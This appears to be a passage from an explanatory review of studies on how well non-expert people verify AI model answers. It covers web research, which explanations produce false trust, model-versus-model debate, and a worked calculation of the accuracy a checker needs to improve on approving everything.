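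Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. Poor pay is an unlikely explanation, because participants earned $17.50 per question, and the later recruits could earn another $15 for each correct answer.

The scores of the ten people who searched alone varied much more. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer holds good searchers back, but their scores do suggest trying a different order, in which checkers research the question before they see the model's answer.

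These questions were also easier for searchers than GPQA's. The group without the model's answers scored 73%, where guessing would give 50%, while GPQA's non-experts scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%. People like GPQA's non-experts would probably be worse at checking a model's answers, since they would understand less of what they found.

### Who checks, and what they find

Outside an experiment, people don't have to spend 20 minutes on research. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were correct. Participants could click through to Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

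Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and so were more likely to accept wrong answers. People also agreed with more of the wrong answers when the chatbot used emojis and warm phrases.

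Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI source did. The web-page result is only limited evidence against checking by web search, because the choice of questions partly explains it. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. Someone who checked would therefore often find a page with the same mistake. Checking should help more on questions where the first few results are right. People also chose for themselves whether to consult a second AI, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

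### What to show the checker

Explanations could help people check a model's answers, since a reader can look for a faulty step. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 125 high-school graduates. Each person judged a model's answers to eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of those answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably could not solve, and paid 25 cents for each correct judgement.

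| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

With arguments on both sides, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that the other explanations mainly persuade people to accept the answer, whether or not it is right. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published results.

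That is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers from the one-sided argument. The finding that nobody did well is firmer, since guessing would have produced 50% correct judgements.

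Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 without access to the web. Those who first read its arguments for both options did better when its own answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. Participants as a whole scored 71%, below the model's 75%.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and reply to each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, which was true half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that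 was not statistically significant.

The group that read debates started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. Its final lead was about 9 points, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling people's judgements helped. With weighted votes, groups went from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 better after a debate than after advice from one model. When the single model disagreed with what people already believed, its advice lowered their accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%.

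Showing people evidence without a verdict may be safer. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its judgement together with its reasoning or its confidence. Seeing only evidence or search results did not make them less accurate when the assistant was wrong. But search results alone also didn't help when the assistant was right, so raters may have ignored them.

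### How good a checker has to be

A checker adds to accuracy only by catching more wrong answers than they reject right ones. If the model is right with probability a, and the checker rejects a share r of its right answers, they must catch more than r × a ÷ (1 − a) of its wrong answers to beat someone who approves everything. For a checker who rejects just 5% of right answers, this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Share of wrong answers the checker must catch |
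|---|---|
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | impossible |

The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a non-expert to improve on it by overruling it, but a non-expert's checks can still help decide which answers an expert should see. In Palod and colleagues' best condition for spotting errors, people rejected about 53% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. At those rates, people checking 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, would flag about 27 of the errors and about 307 right answers. If their judgements were final, they would be correct only 67% of the time, compared with 95% for approving everything. If the flagged answers went to an expert instead, the expert would see about 334 answers containing 27 errors, compared with about 17 errors in a random selection of the same size.

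Those participants couldn't search, and they faced a model that was wrong half the time. People who knew that errors were rare would probably reject fewer right answers, but they might accept more of the wrong ones.
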